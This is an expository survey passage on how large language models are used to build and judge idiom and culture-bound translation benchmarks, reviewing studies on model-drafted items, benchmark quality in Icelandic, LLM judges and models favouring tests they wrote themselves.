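In March 2026, Han, Li and colleagues introduced CulT-Eval, a dataset for Chinese-to-English translation, in *From Words to Worlds*. They gathered Chinese texts that already had English translations, including regional literature, film subtitles and news, and had GPT-5 pick out sentences likely to contain culture-bound expressions. They prompted it to lean towards including doubtful cases, which people could discard later.

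Trained annotators reviewed every candidate. They marked the expression in both languages, explained it in one sentence and gave it a category. Checking and filtering cut about 12,000 candidates to 7,959.

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 2,512 | "Three cobblers", from a proverb about ordinary people pooling their wits |
| Social | 2,399 | "Red tourism", visits to sites from Communist Party history |
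| Material | 1,594 | *Majiazi*, a log shelter |
| Ecological | 833 | "Grain Rain", a period in the traditional calendar |
| Religious | 621 | Confucianism |

This procedure removes bad candidates, but it cannot show how many expressions GPT-5 missed, because the annotators reviewed only what the model had selected. They could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the original texts without the model's help. Some awkward English also survived the checks, such as a sample item in which a man who has made a mistake "promptly retracted from the wrong path".

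Recalling an idiom is harder for a model than spotting one in a text. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models the meanings of 200 Persian idioms and proverbs and asked for a matching expression. Native speakers sorted the answers into categories, and the table shows the percentage in each for five models, all from 2025.

| Model | Right expression | Real expression, wrong meaning | Invented or literal phrase |
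|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5 | 38.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0 | 23.5 | 69.5 |

One model generated "a mouse in a haystack" when prompted for an expression about someone who feels superior to others. This is not a Persian idiom, but a learner could easily mistake it for one.

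Models were also poor at recognising fake expressions. The researchers made up 200 of them, for example by changing a real proverb about the moon not staying behind the clouds into one about the sun. On average across two wordings of the question, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes as real, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62% and Gemma 3 83%. Even a low rate is weak evidence of a model's knowledge, because every expression in this test was fake, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

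These results cast doubt on datasets that use models for both jobs. *IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, June 2026) describes a dataset of more than 12,000 idioms and 190,000 examples, with meanings in English, Arabic and French. Sharara and Abi Akl took idioms from dictionaries, subtitles and slang websites, and had GPT-4-class models generate more. The models also wrote example sentences, meanings and labels, and automatic checks corrected or rejected faulty items.

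The idiom list includes "please speak more slowly", which is not an idiom by any usual definition. Some labels also look wrong. In one sentence, a university's event "stood us up", and the dataset apparently labels this as a literal use. Sharara and Abi Akl acknowledge that machine-written material may have left "residual synthetic biases", and plan broader human checks.

One of their results may reflect such bias. A simple program that weighs the words in a sentence, without using a language model, separated figurative from literal uses with 86.5% accuracy. Some of this success is legitimate, since "illness" suggests the figurative reading of "kicked the bucket" and "yard" suggests the literal one. But machine-written sentences may also contain stock wording that reveals which use is intended.

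### Writing contexts

Pranida and colleagues compared three ways of producing short stories in Javanese and Sundanese, two large languages of Indonesia. Models wrote some stories, native speakers wrote others, and Google Translate translated the rest from Indonesian, with native speakers correcting the translations. Two native speakers judged 50 stories of each kind in each language. The table shows the percentage of stories that both judges considered correct and the percentage that both considered culturally relevant.

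| Source of the stories | Sundanese, correct | Sundanese, relevant | Javanese, correct | Javanese, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86 | 92 | 92 | 74 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Corrected machine translation | 100 | 14 | 100 | 18 |
| Native speakers | 100 | 96 | 100 | 66 |

The best models matched native speakers on cultural relevance but made more mistakes. The translated stories were correct and fluent but seldom about local life, partly because they came from an existing Indonesian collection, while the other stories followed a list of topics that included weddings, food and farming.

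The researchers also trained a program to separate good machine-written stories from bad ones. It was right only 68% of the time on a held-out sample, so it could not replace a speaker of the language.

Other projects had less success with machine drafts, including MIDI in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, let the researchers working on each language choose their method. Of 146 groups, 128 drafted every example by hand and 16 used models for first drafts. Only two of those 16 reported what share of the drafts they kept: 14.6% and 22.0%. At those rates, a group would need roughly 450 to 700 drafts to get 100 usable examples.

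### Drafting translations

Machine-drafted translations can work when qualified people choose and correct them, as they did for MENT, but the results can be very poor without such checks. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined samples from 12 tests used to compare models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

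| Test | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-IS | People translated and adapted it | No severely flawed items |
| IcelandicQA | GPT-4o wrote it, people corrected it | Some errors, but much better than MultiWikiQA-IS |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
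| MultiWikiQA-IS | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote it | Less than half valid |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | Less than 10% valid |
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | No valid items |

In one ARC question, the translation changed "Louis Pasteur" to "Louis Guðmundsson", apparently because the system was replacing foreign names with Icelandic ones. Another question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The same model produced both ARC versions, so how people use a model can matter as much as which one they choose.

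A claim that people translated a dataset doesn't guarantee that they did, either. Belebele, a reading test, was presented as free of machine translation, but one Icelandic answer uses the word for the bird where it should name the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

The annotators knew which tests were machine-made, which may have influenced them. They also agreed poorly on MMLU-IS and HellaSwag-IS, with alphas of 0.31 and 0.22, although none of them accepted any HellaSwag-IS item. The study did not measure whether the errors changed the ranking of models, and none of the tests is about idioms. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but idioms are harder to translate than most school science questions.

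### Writing wrong answers

Writing wrong answers for multiple-choice questions is one of the more promising jobs for a model, because a wrong answer does not have to be a real expression. Wrong answers chosen at random are often too easy to rule out, as Akter and colleagues acknowledge of their Bangla test, and a model can write more plausible ones.

People made two of the four kinds of fake Persian expressions by altering real proverbs. GPT-4o drafted the other two, one imitating the structure of proverbs and one using cultural references, and experts refined them. One human-made kind and one GPT-4o kind were the hardest for models to detect, so the GPT-4o drafts were not obviously easier.

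People still have to check that the answers meant to be wrong are wrong, since researchers found a faulty option in almost a fifth of the questions they checked in *G-IdiomAlign*.

### Assigning labels and scores

Models can assign broad labels fairly well. In *Conceptual Networks for Cross-Linguistic Idiomatic Expressions* (2026), GPT-4 labelled 150 glossed idioms for nine features, such as whether the idiom expresses an emotion. It agreed with the human labels 82% of the time but often mislabelled culture-specific idioms. For example, it labelled "Should one eat mangoes or count trees?", from the Indian language Bagri, as emotional and positive, whereas the human labels were communication and social.

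Marking the exact words that carry cultural meaning is harder. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared a model's markings with those of people from five African communities, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.46 for finding the right category but 0.09 for marking the same words. People tended to mark short phrases such as "fried dough", while the model marked whole sentences. Clearer instructions might reduce some of this difference. The human annotators scored only 0.42 against one another on where a phrase begins and ends.

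Models judge translation quality better when people have already supplied the meaning. Han and colleagues built a metric called ACRE, in which Grok 4.1 Fast first checks a translation against the annotators' explanation of the expression. It gives zero to a translation with the wrong meaning and scores the rest for fidelity and clarity, with stricter rules for facts and institutions than for idioms and slang.

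ACRE's Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.684, compared with 0.445 for COMET and 0.302 for BLEU. ACRE had an advantage, because the other metrics did not receive the explanations. In a further test on one model's translations, removing the explanations lowered ACRE's correlation from 0.88 to 0.62, while removing the reference translations lowered it only to 0.85. A one-sentence explanation may therefore be the most valuable thing an expert can give an LLM judge.

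Results without such help are mixed. In *VIVID* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored explanations of Vietnamese idioms and agreed closely with native speakers (0.79 after correcting for chance). That was the best result from four prompts, so it may slightly overstate the agreement. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated with those of individual annotators at 0.69 to 0.79. But the annotators rated Atlas-Chat 27B, a model built for Moroccan Arabic, above Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the judge rated Claude higher. For the Persian expressions, chance-corrected agreement between LLM judges and people ranged from 0.06 to 0.60, even though the judges could search the web.

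LLM judges also flag different errors from people. *JuICE* (2026) collected 7,470 errors in models' answers across several countries and languages. The LLM judges mostly found language mistakes and checkable inaccuracies, while people found more errors that depended on local understanding. When GPT-5.4 judged translations of Soviet film subtitles for Zamaraeva and colleagues, only a small share of the problems it flagged concerned the famous lines. Few of those matched the difficulty that the expert analysis had identified, although another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether they matched.

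### Tests that favour their author

A model cannot propose an idiom it has not learned. Suppose a language has 1,000 common idioms and a model has learned 600 of them. If the model writes the list for a test, the test will contain only those 600, and the model could score close to 100% when its score on all 1,000 should be 60%. Having the model search real text for idioms reduces this problem, because it may flag an odd phrase even if it cannot interpret it. But it could still miss an unfamiliar idiom that also makes sense literally.

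The best evidence of favouritism in translation comes from *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best and ties are possible.

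| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. The researchers define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means that the model ranks better on its own test. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) ÷ 2, or −0.55.

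Claude's self-bias varied greatly with the direction of translation. It was −0.62 from Bemba to English but +0.14 from English to Bemba, when Claude wrote the test in English. The likely reason is that models write varied English but repeat a few patterns in languages they are weak in, and a model seems to translate its own patterns better than other models do. In the Bemba and Aymara tests, 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition.

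Two changes reduced the bias. Scoring with MetricX moved Claude's average from −0.55 to −0.09, though GPT-4.1's moved only from −0.29 to −0.24. Keeping only the 50 most varied of the 200 texts also helped. The bias mattered less when the three models ranked clearly weaker ones, which they all put in the same order. Xu and colleagues had no human ratings of these translations, and their texts were not idiom tests. But a model-written test of Yoruba idioms would have the same conditions that produced the strongest bias.

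Wrong answer keys also inflate a model's score on a test it wrote, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. For example, a model that thinks the Yoruba idiom "fish or crab?" is only about food could write that into the answer key and later get full marks for it. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied seven models that wrote their own tests of mathematics and language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of this self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Combining several models' tests and using their answers to correct the keys raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.66 to 0.83. This would help less with an idiom that none of the models knows.

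There is less evidence that a test favours models related to the one that wrote it, but related models can miss the same mistakes. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe a test of gender bias for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of translations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them. Icelandic uses one masculine noun for most occupations, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented feminine forms, including one for "writer". Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 87% of the Icelandic pairs, a rate the researchers consider too high.

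### Dividing the work

| Language level | What a model can do | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of text, such as Chinese | Search texts, draft contexts, translations and wrong answers, and score translations using human glosses | Check every item, and read some texts without the model's help to find missed expressions |
| Some text, such as Persian or Icelandic | Draft contexts and wrong answers | Supply the expressions and glosses, correct every draft, and judge the translations |
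| Little text, such as Yoruba or Bemba | Draft the English parts, such as English glosses based on a speaker's explanation | Supply the expressions and everything written in the language, and judge the translations |

The levels are only a starting point. MIDI classes Javanese as low-resource and Emirati Arabic as medium-resource, yet GPT-4o wrote usable Javanese stories while GPT-5's Emirati dialogues were almost worthless. A short trial is a better guide. The time per usable item is the time to check one draft divided by the share of drafts that people keep. If checking takes two minutes and writing from scratch takes eight, drafts save time only if people keep more than a quarter of them. One *Global PIQA* group kept 14.6%, and at that rate each usable item would take almost 14 minutes.

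Using a commercial model to draft or check private test items also makes them more likely to leak. The dataset should record which model drafted or checked each item, so anyone comparing systems can leave out the items that one of those systems, or a closely related model, helped to make.
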